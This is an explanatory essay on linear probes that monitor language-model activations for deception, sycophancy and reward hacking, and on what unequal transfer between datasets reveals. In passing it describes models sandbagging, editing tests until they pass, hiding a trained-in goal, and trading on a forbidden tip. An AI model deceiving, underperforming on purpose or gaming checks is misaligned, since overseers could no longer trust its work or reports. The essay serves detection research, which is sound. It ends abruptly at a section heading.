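# What unequal transfer between datasets reveals about probes for deception, sycophancy and reward hacking

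## What is a misbehavior probe, and what does a transfer matrix record?

A misbehavior probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) and predicts whether the model is misbehaving. The misbehavior may be deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), or reward hacking (earning a high score on a task without really doing it). To build a probe, researchers run the model on labeled examples, save the activations, and train the classifier to predict the labels. This training does not change the language model.

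In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes how researchers first used probes to study language. They trained a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations, and took success as a sign that the representations encoded that property. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how others later used probes as safety monitors, which are often faster and need less compute than classifiers that read the model's text.

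A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful prompts on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google. One probe scored 98.8 percent on data like its training data but 7.5 percent on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful prompts, so it had not learned to detect harmfulness in general. Researchers therefore test each probe on datasets it was not trained on. The scores for every pair of training and test datasets form a table called the transfer matrix.

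### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the standard picture, described in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's components read from this vector, compute something, and add the result back in.

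The components come in layers, and each layer makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step (often called an MLP) transforms what is already at the position. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

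The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. A 50-token reply therefore yields 1,600 vectors, or about 6.5 million numbers. Attention lets each position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the entire text.

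A simple probe usually uses one layer rather than all 6.5 million numbers, and the positions in that layer are reduced to a single score, either by taking the last token or by averaging over all the tokens of the reply. This choice can matter a good deal. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained sycophancy probes on replies that followed a template and differed mainly in their final word. Probes that used the last token did better than probes that averaged, because averaging diluted the informative word with the template around it. Averaging did better for judging whether a conversation has high stakes, because the evidence is spread over the whole text.

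### Fitting a linear probe

Most of these probes are linear. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector x. The list of weights, w, is the probe direction. A response's score is the projection w·x, which is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight.

There are two common ways to find w. The simpler one, the difference of class means, subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive examples: w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest). Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a deceptive average of (3, 3) and an honest average of (1, 2). Then w = (2, 1), and a new response with activations (2, 4) scores 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. The honest average scores 4 and the deceptive average scores 9, so the new response looks deceptive because its score is closer to 9.

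Logistic regression instead treats the score as evidence for a probability,

p(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

and adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit from chasing accidents of the training set. The practical difference is that the class means ignore how much examples vary around their averages. Logistic regression can put a large weight on a number that shifts only slightly between the classes, provided it shifts reliably. That makes it a strong detector on familiar data. It also means that two probes fitted to the same examples may depend on different properties of the activations.

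Both procedures return a direction that separates the two sets of examples. They use no definition of deception, so any difference between the sets can contribute to that direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) suggests that linear probes may blend general behavioral features with surface cues specific to a dataset. A surface cue is a feature, such as a prompt template or a style of wording, that correlates with the label in one dataset but is not the misbehavior itself.

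### Measuring a probe with AUROC

The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen misbehaving example higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

AUROC is the fraction of deceptive-honest pairs in which the probe scores the deceptive response higher, with a tie counting as half. For example, a probe might score four deceptive responses 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four honest ones 8, 5, 2 and 1, which makes 16 pairs. The deceptive response scoring 9 outscores all four honest ones, those scoring 7 and 6 outscore three each, and the one scoring 3 outscores two. That is 12 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that ranks at random gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. An AUROC well below 0.5 is called an inversion, because the probe mostly ranks honest examples above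 misbehaving ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to all eight would leave it at 0.75. Bajwa and Poesio prefer this measure because raw scores from different kinds of probe, or on different datasets, do not share a scale.

A working monitor also needs a cut-off, and a probe with a decent AUROC can still perform poorly once one is set. In the example, a cut-off that flags no honest response must be at least 8, and it then catches one deceptive response in four. Researchers often choose the cut-off by the false positive rate they will tolerate. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, ran their probe on 10,000 samples of ordinary chat and set the cut-off at a 1 percent false positive rate, so that about 100 of the samples would trigger it.

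### What the datasets contain

A transfer matrix is only as meaningful as its datasets, and these differ in what makes an example count as misbehavior.

In instructed pairs, the label comes from the prompt. In an example from Casademunt and colleagues, one prompt tells the model that its role is to provide accurate information, and the other tells it to provide false information. The reply in both cases is the same true sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Because the probe reads identical words, any difference in activations must come from the instruction.

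In role-play datasets, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure. The model plays a secret service agent at a facility that may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label that reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since it seemed to be writing fiction. They raise the same doubt about the insider trading scenario, a longer test in which the model acts as a trading bot and gets a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, it has to explain the trade to its boss. This doubt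 applies to any transfer matrix that includes these datasets, because a probe that fails on the role-play column may be missing deception, or it may be correctly not flagging fiction as deception.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, as when a model gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous chemistry that it could answer correctly. The label depends on what the model can do, which a reader can't tell from the text of the answer.

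Sycophancy datasets depend on what the user believes. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's examples, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply agrees, and the candid one says it is in Kyrgyzstan. In 29 percent of their candid examples, the user is right and the model honestly agrees, so that agreement alone doesn't determine the label. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they never checked whether their probes could tell honest agreement from sycophantic agreement.

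Reward hacking in code looks quite different. A model asked to fix a bug may edit the tests until they pass and leave the bug in place. It can do this without stating anything false, so it is unclear whether a probe for lying would have anything to detect.

Finally, model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test detection methods on them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, although one of them does have it and is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a reader could not tell from the text which model is lying. The ground-truth labels come from knowing how each model was trained.

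### The Apollo Research study

The best-known test of whether probes transfer from one kind of dataset to another is by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. They read activations at layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open model from Meta.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to build training data for a deception probe. One prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person", the other asks for a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows each as the model's reply. The last five tokens of the reply are left out, so the probe reads activations from a fragment like "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false. The aim is to make the probe depend on the intention to deceive set by the prompt, rather than on whether the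 finished statement is true.

The Apollo team compared several kinds of probe on these data, including logistic regression and difference of means. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from chat unrelated to deception, while the methods performed fairly similarly at separating deceptive responses from honest ones.

The probe was trained only on facts recited under two kinds of instruction, but it performed surprisingly well on situations absent from its training data. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging. Bajwa and Poesio report a score of 0.964 on 371 role-play scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive answer.

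The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and later work that Natarajan and colleagues review found that probes of this type flagged fiction and harmless role-play. That work suggests that such probes may partly separate recalling facts from other activities, such as writing science fiction. A probe could naturally pick up this cue from training data made entirely of facts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used nearly the same training prompts and found a cruder failure, in which models that habitually used double negatives or repeated the options of a multiple-choice question set off the probe.

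It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the recipe and how much from the model. Bajwa and Poesio used the same design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller relative, and their best probe reached only 0.706 on the same role-play set. They think scale is the likely reason, but they did not test their pipeline on a larger model.

The study measured transfer in only one direction, from simple training data to realistic scenarios. That makes sense for building a monitor, because simple data are easy to produce and realistic examples of deception are scarce, but it fills in only one row of the transfer matrix. A probe trained on insider trading and tested on the instructed pairs would fill in part of another row, and it might not score close to 0.96.

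### The full table

A complete transfer matrix has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds each probe's score on held-out examples from its own dataset. Here is an invented one for two datasets, A and B:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Each probe does well on the dataset it was trained on. When tested on the other dataset, the probe trained on A keeps most of its performance, while the probe trained on B loses most of it. The transfer asymmetry is 0.92 − 0.65 = 0.27.

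A real transfer matrix can be perfectly symmetric. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about three subjects, including history and science, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All six scores for training on one subject and testing on another were 1.000. But the subjects all used the same prompt template, and *Rift* points out that a probe that recognized only the template would have produced the same scores. Perfect symmetry therefore doesn't show that the probes found a general representation of deception.

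Probes sometimes transfer better in one direction than the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on instruction with lies it told without being asked. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies were nearly perfect on the instructed ones, while probes trained on the instructed lies did less well on the spontaneous ones. The paper suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception.

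That is a claim about what the probe has picked up, inferred from the pattern of scores in a table. The question here is what researchers can conclude about the feature a probe uses when they fill in the whole matrix and find that transfer is stronger in one direction than in the other. In the invented table, A's probe may have found something common to both datasets while B's probe relied on a cue found only in B. But dataset A might also be harder for every probe, so a fair comparison has to take each dataset's own diagonal score into account, which is the idea behind normalized transfer.

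### The probe's feature, the model's concepts and the causes of behavior

A statement about a probe is easily mistaken for a statement about the model, so we need to distinguish between the feature the probe uses, the concepts the model represents, and the features that cause the model's behavior.

The feature a probe uses is whatever property of the activations changes its score. It depends on the training examples as well as the model, so changing the examples' template can produce a probe that uses a different feature, even on the same model.

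The concepts a model represents are a larger matter. A model might have a perfectly good representation of deception that a given probe misses, because a prompt template separated the training examples just as well. Barez and colleagues accordingly warn against inferring from a probe's low accuracy that the model does not encode a property. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations. It does not show that the model does anything with it, since the residual stream can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. (Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that do influence behavior. Discussions of what a probe "uses" need the looser sense.)

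To find causes, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes the probe direction from an activation h by subtracting the part that lies along it,

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w,

and then checks whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the removed information mattered. If it does not, little follows, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere. Researchers can also go the other way and add the direction, which is called steering.

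In such experiments, a direction can detect deception well without having the expected causal effect. On AI Liar, a small set of deception scenarios, Bajwa and Poesio's averaged logistic-regression probe had an AUROC above 0.95. But when they fitted directions in the same way and added them to the activations of honest transcripts, the model became slightly less inclined, rather than more, to judge those transcripts deceptive. The change was at most about 9 percent of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts.

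*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that probes transferred better when they came from spontaneous lies, while steering directions transferred better when they came from instructed lies. The AUROC table alone, which measures detection, would therefore have been a poor guide to which direction changes what the model does.

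## Why would a probe transfer better one way than the other?

Suppose every deceptive reply in dataset A follows one prompt template and every honest reply follows another, while dataset B uses a single template throughout. A probe trained on A can tell the classes apart partly by template, but this won't help it on B. A probe trained on B has to rely on other differences between deceptive and honest replies, which may well be present in A too. The probe trained on B should therefore transfer better.

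*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a case that fits this account, using emotion probes trained either on texts rich in emotional keywords or on clinical vignettes that conveyed emotion without them. In all six model variants, the probes transferred better from the vignettes to the keyword-rich texts than in the other direction. The paper concludes that the probes trained on keyword-rich texts relied partly on words that the vignettes lack.

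A low score can also come from the test dataset. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still has to write. Across three models, probes trained on natural text beat a baseline computed from the test dataset in 29 of 44 transfer tests. They did so in only 2 of 6 tests on GSM8K, compared with 27 of 38 on other datasets. The training set also appears to matter, since probes trained on synthetic tasks beat the baseline in only 2 of 28 tests, both from a dataset called Count to one called Countdown.

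The labeling method may also matter. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, the instructed lies got their labels from the prompt, while a judge model labeled the spontaneous ones by reading the replies. The paper suggests that the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probe trained on them from relying on features specific to one setting. The mathematics of AUROC can distinguish between some of these explanations, but not all.

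### From activations to AUROC

Let δ be the average activation vector of the misbehaving examples minus that of the honest ones. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary around their class average. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual activations, and its other entries measure how pairs of activations vary together.

On average, a probe with direction w scores misbehaving examples w·δ higher than honest ones, and within each class its scores have variance wᵀΣw. Now draw one example from each class at random and subtract the honest score from the misbehaving one. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, so does this difference. Its mean is w·δ, and its variance is 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of two independent draws add up. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

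AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z.

The ratio w·δ / √(wᵀΣw) is the separation d', the distance between the two classes' mean scores, measured in standard deviations. The formula then simplifies to AUROC = Φ(d'/√2). A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.760, and separations of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.921, 0.983 and 0.998. AUROC changes very little when the separation is already large, so a fall from 0.998 to 0.983 looks trivial even though the separation has dropped by a quarter.

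This is a textbook result. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove it in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* without requiring the two classes to have the same spread, as long as Σ is the average of their covariances. They also found that most distributions of real probe scores are roughly bell-shaped. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness and is zero for a bell curve, was within 0.5 of zero in 73 percent of cases.

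### Moving a probe to another dataset

Fisher's discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹δ, is the direction that gives the largest separation on a dataset, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on activations that vary widely within a class. Logistic regression finds nearly the same direction when the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

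Let w_A and w_B be the best probes for the two datasets, and let d'_A and d'_B be the separations they achieve on their own datasets. When we test w_A on B, its separation is

w_A·δ_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ_B w_A).

Because w_B = Σ_B⁻¹δ_B, we can replace δ_B with Σ_B w_B. The separation then becomes c × d'_B, where

c = w_Aᵀ Σ_B w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ_B w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ_B w_B)),

and therefore

AUROC(A to B) = Φ(c × d'_B / √2).

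The quantity c is the correlation between the two probes' scores on examples of the same class in B. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two probe directions, weighted by B's covariance.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte derive this relation as a step toward a different result, and they do not compare A-to-B with B-to-A. Applied in the other direction, it gives a score of Φ(c' × d'_A / √2), where c' is the correlation between the same two probes' scores on A. The two transfer scores can differ because one dataset is easier than the other, which makes d'_A and d'_B unequal, or because the probes agree more closely on one dataset than on the other, which makes c and c' unequal.

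Normalized transfer removes the difference in difficulty by dividing the transferred probe's separation by the test dataset's diagonal separation. This leaves c in one direction and c' in the other.

### Asymmetry that only repeats the diagonals

Suppose each activation vector has two features, one that tracks deception and one that tracks the prompt template. In dataset A, deceptive examples are higher on both features by an average of 2, so δ_A = (2, 2). In dataset B, they are higher by the same amount on only the deception feature, so δ_B = (2, 0). The features have variance 1 and vary independently in both datasets, so Σ_A and Σ_B are both the identity matrix I.

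The best probes are then w_A = (2, 2) and w_B = (2, 0). w_A has a separation of √8, or 2.83, and an AUROC of 0.977 on A, while w_B has a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 0.921 on B.

When each probe is tested on the other dataset, the probe trained on B transfers better. The probe trained on A has w_A·δ_B = 4 and a standard deviation of √8 on B, so its separation is 1.41 and its AUROC is 0.841. The probe trained on B has w_B·δ_A = 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on A, so its separation is 2 and its AUROC is 0.921.

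| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| B | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The asymmetry of 0.08 in AUROC comes entirely from A being the easier dataset, even though it matches the intuition about cues, which predicts that the probe that uses the template will do worse on the other dataset. Normalized transfer is the same in both directions, at 1.41/2 = 0.707 from A to B and 2/2.83 = 0.707 from B to A. The diagonal had already shown that A is easier.

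If the two datasets' covariance matrices are equal, or differ only by a constant factor, the correlation between the probes is the same on both datasets. The transfer score is then higher on the dataset with the higher diagonal score, meaning the score of a probe trained and tested on that same dataset. The probe trained on the harder dataset will therefore appear to generalize better. Subtle examples tend to make a dataset harder, so better transfer from them may not show that they teach a probe something more general.

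Even two identical probes can have unequal transfer scores. Suppose A and B contain the same deception feature but A is noisier, so the best direction, which is the same for both, separates the classes by 1 standard deviation in A and by 3 in B. A probe trained on either dataset then scores 0.760 on A and 0.983 on B, so transfer from A to B scores 0.22 higher than transfer from B to A.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before probe researchers did. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity recorded under one condition, such as looking at objects, and test them under another, such as touching those objects. Several groups found that classifiers transferred better in one direction, and some proposed explanations based on how the brain represents things.

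Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, tested whether noise alone could make transfer unequal. They simulated a brain region of 900 voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain, 392 of which responded differently to two conditions. The two simulated datasets had the same response pattern and 16 trials per condition, and differed only in their noise. Training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one gave higher accuracy than the reverse. The gap exceeded 10 percent when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other. When the noise was equal, there was no clear asymmetry.

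Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck attribute the effect to how classifiers place their boundaries. When the training data are well separated, many boundaries classify them correctly, and the one the classifier learns may separate noisier data poorly. That may add to the asymmetry, but the formula produces one even when both probes are perfect. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also observe that most published results show better transfer from the noisier data. They advise researchers to report both directions and to take the better one as evidence that the two conditions share a representation. They argue that the asymmetry can also suggest that the voxels informative in one dataset are a subset of those informative in the other, but only when the noise levels are similar.

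Noisy training data are not necessarily better. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), a theoretical paper, describes situations in which a classifier learns faster from clean data collected elsewhere, such as controlled laboratory data, than from noisy data from the target itself. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the theoretical result keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data, whereas A-to-B and B-to-A differ in both. A fair comparison of two probes uses the same column of the matrix. Normalized transfer does this by comparing each transferred probe with the probe trained on the test dataset.

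### Asymmetry that survives normalization

Suppose the only change to the worked example is that B uses many different templates, none connected to the label, which raises the variance of the template feature there from 1 to 9. Then Σ_B = diag(1, 9), the matrix with 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The average difference between the classes is still (2, 0).

The best probe for B still gives the template feature no weight, so its AUROC stays at 0.921 on both datasets. The probe trained on A adds the template feature into every score, and on B that feature is now mostly noise. The variance of its scores on B rises from 8 to 2² × 1 + 2² × 9 = 40, so its separation falls to 4/√40 = 0.632 and its AUROC to 0.673.

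| | Template has variance 1 in B | Template has variance 9 in B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, A to B | 0.841 | 0.673 |
| AUROC, B to A | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Normalized transfer, A to B | 0.707 | 0.316 |
| Normalized transfer, B to A | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The diagonal scores are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the new gap in normalized transfer. The gap arises because the probes' scores correlate at 0.707 on A but only 0.316 on B. The probe trained on A gives weight to something that varies widely in B independently of the label.

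For the best linear probes, then, unequal normalized transfer is evidence that the two datasets scatter differently, not just that one is harder. It can expose a cue only if the cue varies in the test dataset. If B had used one fixed template, the cue would have added little or no noise to the scores, and the probe trained on A could have scored fairly well on B.

Normalization can shrink the transfer gap in real data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* uses a similar correction called retention, which divides the transferred probe's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the two classes) by the diagonal score, the balanced accuracy of the probe trained on the test dataset. The probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.980 on the instructed ones, where the diagonal score was 1.000. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on the spontaneous ones,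 where the diagonal score was 0.934. The raw scores differ by 0.087, but the retentions, 0.980 and 0.956, differ by only 0.024. Most of the raw gap therefore corresponds to the difference in difficulty between the datasets.

Retention makes poor transfer look better than it is, because a probe that guessed at random on the spontaneous lies would still retain 0.5/0.934, or 54 percent. Separation avoids this problem because random guessing gives a separation of zero. From instructed to spontaneous, the AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.981 on the diagonal. These correspond to separations of 1.97 and 2.93, so the normalized transfer was 0.67.

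The calculation doesn't work in the other direction, where the AUROC was 0.999 against a diagonal of 1.000, because a perfect AUROC corresponds to an infinite separation. Normalized transfer would be 0.83 if the true diagonal were 0.9999 and 0.72 if it were 0.99999, so it is hard to say how lopsided this pair is after normalization. A difference in training positions also complicates the comparison, because the instructed probe did best when trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the reply, so the two probes did not learn from the same positions.

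Diagonal scores close to 1.0 are common in this literature, and normalized transfer is least reliable when they are that high. The comparison would be better with harder test examples, on which even a probe trained on the same dataset makes some mistakes.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

Researchers often compare probes by the plain cosine between their directions, which doesn't account for how the activations vary. In the worked example, the plain cosine between (2, 2) and (2, 0) is 0.707 whether the template has variance 1 or 9 in B, even though raising the variance from 1 to 9 lowers the A-to-B score from 0.841 to 0.673.

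Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a weighted version called the Mahalanobis cosine. It has the same form as c but uses the full covariance of the test data, which includes the difference between the classes as well as the scatter within them. They trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and on lying scenarios, and compared the cosines with the transfer AUROC. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the plain cosine.

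One proposed explanation for the difference between the plain cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine is the shape of the activations. Each activation vector in the model has 8,192 numbers, but the activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights in the thousands of remaining directions and still give almost the same scores. The plain cosine reflects all those differences, but they barely affect the Mahalanobis cosine.

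The later paper by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison on three models and 24 datasets, which covered truthfulness, gender classification and ordinary language tasks. In every condition R² was at least 0.935 for the Mahalanobis cosine, while for the plain cosine it ranged from 0.057 to 0.723. They also worked out why the relation is so nearly a straight line. If s is the separation of the transferred probe and z is the best separation possible on the test dataset, then

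Mahalanobis cosine = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

The ratio s/z is c, the cosine weighted by the within-class covariance. As s grows, AUROC levels off towards 1 and the Mahalanobis cosine levels off in almost the same way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Plotting AUROC against c instead gives an S-shaped curve, and on the paper's main data the R² of a straight-line fit dropped from 0.98 to 0.83. The lower R² doesn't make c a worse description of transfer, because c fits the theory exactly along a curve.

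For questions about asymmetry, c is a better choice than the Mahalanobis cosine, which uses the full covariance and so reintroduces the effect of the test dataset's difficulty. In the first worked example, c is 0.707 in both directions, but the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.816 from A to B and 0.866 from B to A. The Mahalanobis cosine reproduces the asymmetry in the AUROC table, as a good predictor of AUROC should, so it can't show whether any asymmetry remains after removing the effect of difficulty.

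Both cosines also require labeled examples from the test dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the transfer directly. The cosines are useful for explaining the resulting score. They explain it less well for some probes. For example, R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe on the test dataset was a difference of class means.

### Is one concept broader than the other?

Transfer may also be unequal because one dataset's concept contains the other's. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck describe a 2009 study by Eger and colleagues of how the brain represents quantities. Classifiers trained on digits also worked on groups of dots, but those trained on dots did not work on digits. Eger and colleagues took this as support for a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to numbers of dots have also come to respond to digits. Under that model, a classifier trained on digits would learn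 to use the neurons that respond to both.

*Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* applies the same logic to consciousness. According to one theory, a stimulus that a person notices triggers the same processing as one they miss, plus additional activity. A classifier trained on unseen stimuli should then work on seen ones, while one trained on seen stimuli should work less well on unseen ones. But the paper found that the brain encodes seen stimuli more reliably, and a difference in reliability can produce the same asymmetry by itself.

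In both examples, training on the narrower set is supposed to transfer better. It would be just as reasonable to expect a probe for deception in general to detect outright lies, and a probe for outright lies to miss other deception. The formula shows that either expectation can be right, depending on what "broader" means.

Unequal transfer may mean that every example in A contains everything found in B and something more. In the first worked example, where δ_A = (2, 2) and δ_B = (2, 0), training on the narrower set, B, and testing on A gives 0.921, against 0.841 in the other direction, but normalized transfer is equal. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated a case where the informative voxels of one dataset were a small subset of the other's, and found that training on the subset transferred better even at equal noise levels. The formula suggests that a difference in difficulty could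 explain this result too, since a dataset with more informative voxels is easier to classify.

"Broader" may also mean that A contains more kinds of examples. Suppose half the deceptive examples in A are outright lies and half are misleading omissions, while B contains only lies. Let honest examples center on (0, 0), lies on (3, 0) and omissions on (0, 3), each with variance 1 in every direction.

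The best linear probe for A gives the two features equal weight, and it scores 0.933 on A and 0.933 on B. The probe trained on B uses only the first feature. It scores 0.983 on B, but on A it ranks lies at 0.983 and omissions at 0.5, which average out to 0.742. Now the broader training set transfers better, and it still does so after normalization, with 0.71 from A to B and about 0.43 from B to A. (The deceptive scores from B's probe have two humps on A, so the bell-curve formula is only approximate there. It gives 0.767 instead of 0.742.)

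In this case, B's probe transfers badly only because its training data contains no omissions. It detects lies perfectly well and uses no cue. Someone who saw only the table and applied the intuition about cues might wrongly conclude that the probe relies on a cue found only in B.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes a more flexible model, in which some directions work in a single domain, such as fiction or ethics, some work in several, and some may work in all. In this model, when a probe is trained on domain A and tested on domain B, its AUROC above chance equals the total weight it puts on directions that A and B share. Transfer is asymmetric when A's probe and B's probe put different total weight on those shared directions. When Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted the model to their results, the largest weights went to directions shared by three to six domains, not to a single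 general direction.

Their model allows for partial overlap, unlike a simple choice between broad and narrow, but it has no term for the difficulty of the test dataset. Under this model, the two identical probes above, which scored 0.760 on the noisy dataset and 0.983 on the clean one, would have to differ in how much they use the shared direction.

### Why the scores cannot name the feature

Even a complete matrix of exact scores leaves the identity of the feature open. To see why, suppose that every activation vector x passes through the same invertible linear map M and becomes Mx. The difference between the class means becomes Mδ, and the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. The best probe for the new activations is

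(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹Mδ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w.

This probe gives Mx the score w·x, which is the same score the old probe gave x. This holds for every example, so no cell of the matrix changes.

The map M can rotate, stretch or mix the activations, and it can also swap the two features in the worked example. Suppose the feature common to A and B is a formal style of writing, which happens to go with the deceptive label in both datasets, and the additional feature in A is deception. The table would be the same, and B's probe would still transfer better, but it would detect only formal writing. Good transfer may depend on a cue that the datasets have in common, as with the shared template in *Rift*.

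The proof applies to Fisher's discriminant. Most logistic-regression probes also carry a penalty on large weights, which makes them sensitive to scale. If we double the size of one activation, half the weight has the same effect on the score and incurs a quarter of the penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that such probes therefore favor directions along which the activations vary a lot. If a cue lies along one of those directions, the probe may depend on it more than on a more reliable feature.

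Holstege and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data containing one genuine feature, one cue and many noise features. The cue was five times as large as the genuine feature and agreed with the label in 90 percent of the 1,000 training examples, but in only half of the test data. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the cue and used the noise features to fit the training examples on which the cue was wrong. They then tried whitening, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. When there were fewer noise features than training examples, whitening made accuracy on the test data nearly perfect.

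A lopsided matrix may therefore partly reflect how large a cue is in the activations, and whitening the activations before training is an easy way to check. Whitening does not identify which feature the probe learned, though. Swapping two features leaves the penalty unchanged, so the argument about formal writing also applies to penalized probes.

Correcting for covariance has its own cost, at least when the probe moves between models. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used unlabeled sentences to line up the activations of different language models and then carried probes from one model to another. They compared a range of probes by replacing Σ in Fisher's discriminant with

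(1 − γ)Σ + γ(tr(Σ)/d)I,

where tr(Σ)/d is the average variance of the d activations. Setting γ to 0 gives Fisher's discriminant, and setting it to 1 gives the difference of class means.

Alpman and Altun found that in their first set of model pairs, transfer improved steadily on all four main tasks as the shrinkage parameter γ approached 1. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether statements are true, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUROC within a single model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it across models from 0.81 to 0.82. They also found that probes with little shrinkage put a lot of weight on directions along which activations vary only slightly, and that these probes transferred worse.

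This result is compatible with the benefits of whitening because the two studies changed different things. The simulation by Holstege and colleagues changed the relation between the cue and the label, while Alpman and Altun changed the model. For transfer between datasets, this shows only that the best probe when training and testing on the same dataset need not be the best when testing on another. Normalized transfer can exceed 1 if the probe trained on the test dataset is poor, for instance because it had too few examples.

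The matrix is also computed as if every dataset's labels were correct. In the earlier example, where normalized transfer was 0.316 from A to B and 0.707 from B to A, the first feature could be whether a statement is false and the second whether the model means to mislead. In A, the deceptive replies are both false and meant to mislead. In B, the labels record only falsehood, so honest mistakes are labeled deceptive and misleading truths are labeled honest. Intent then varies freely within both classes of B, as the template did.

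The means, covariances and scores are all the same as before. But now A's probe is the better detector of deception, because it takes intent into account. It scores only 0.673 on B because B's labels leave out part of what deception is.

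## Does a probe trained on one kind of deception detect another?

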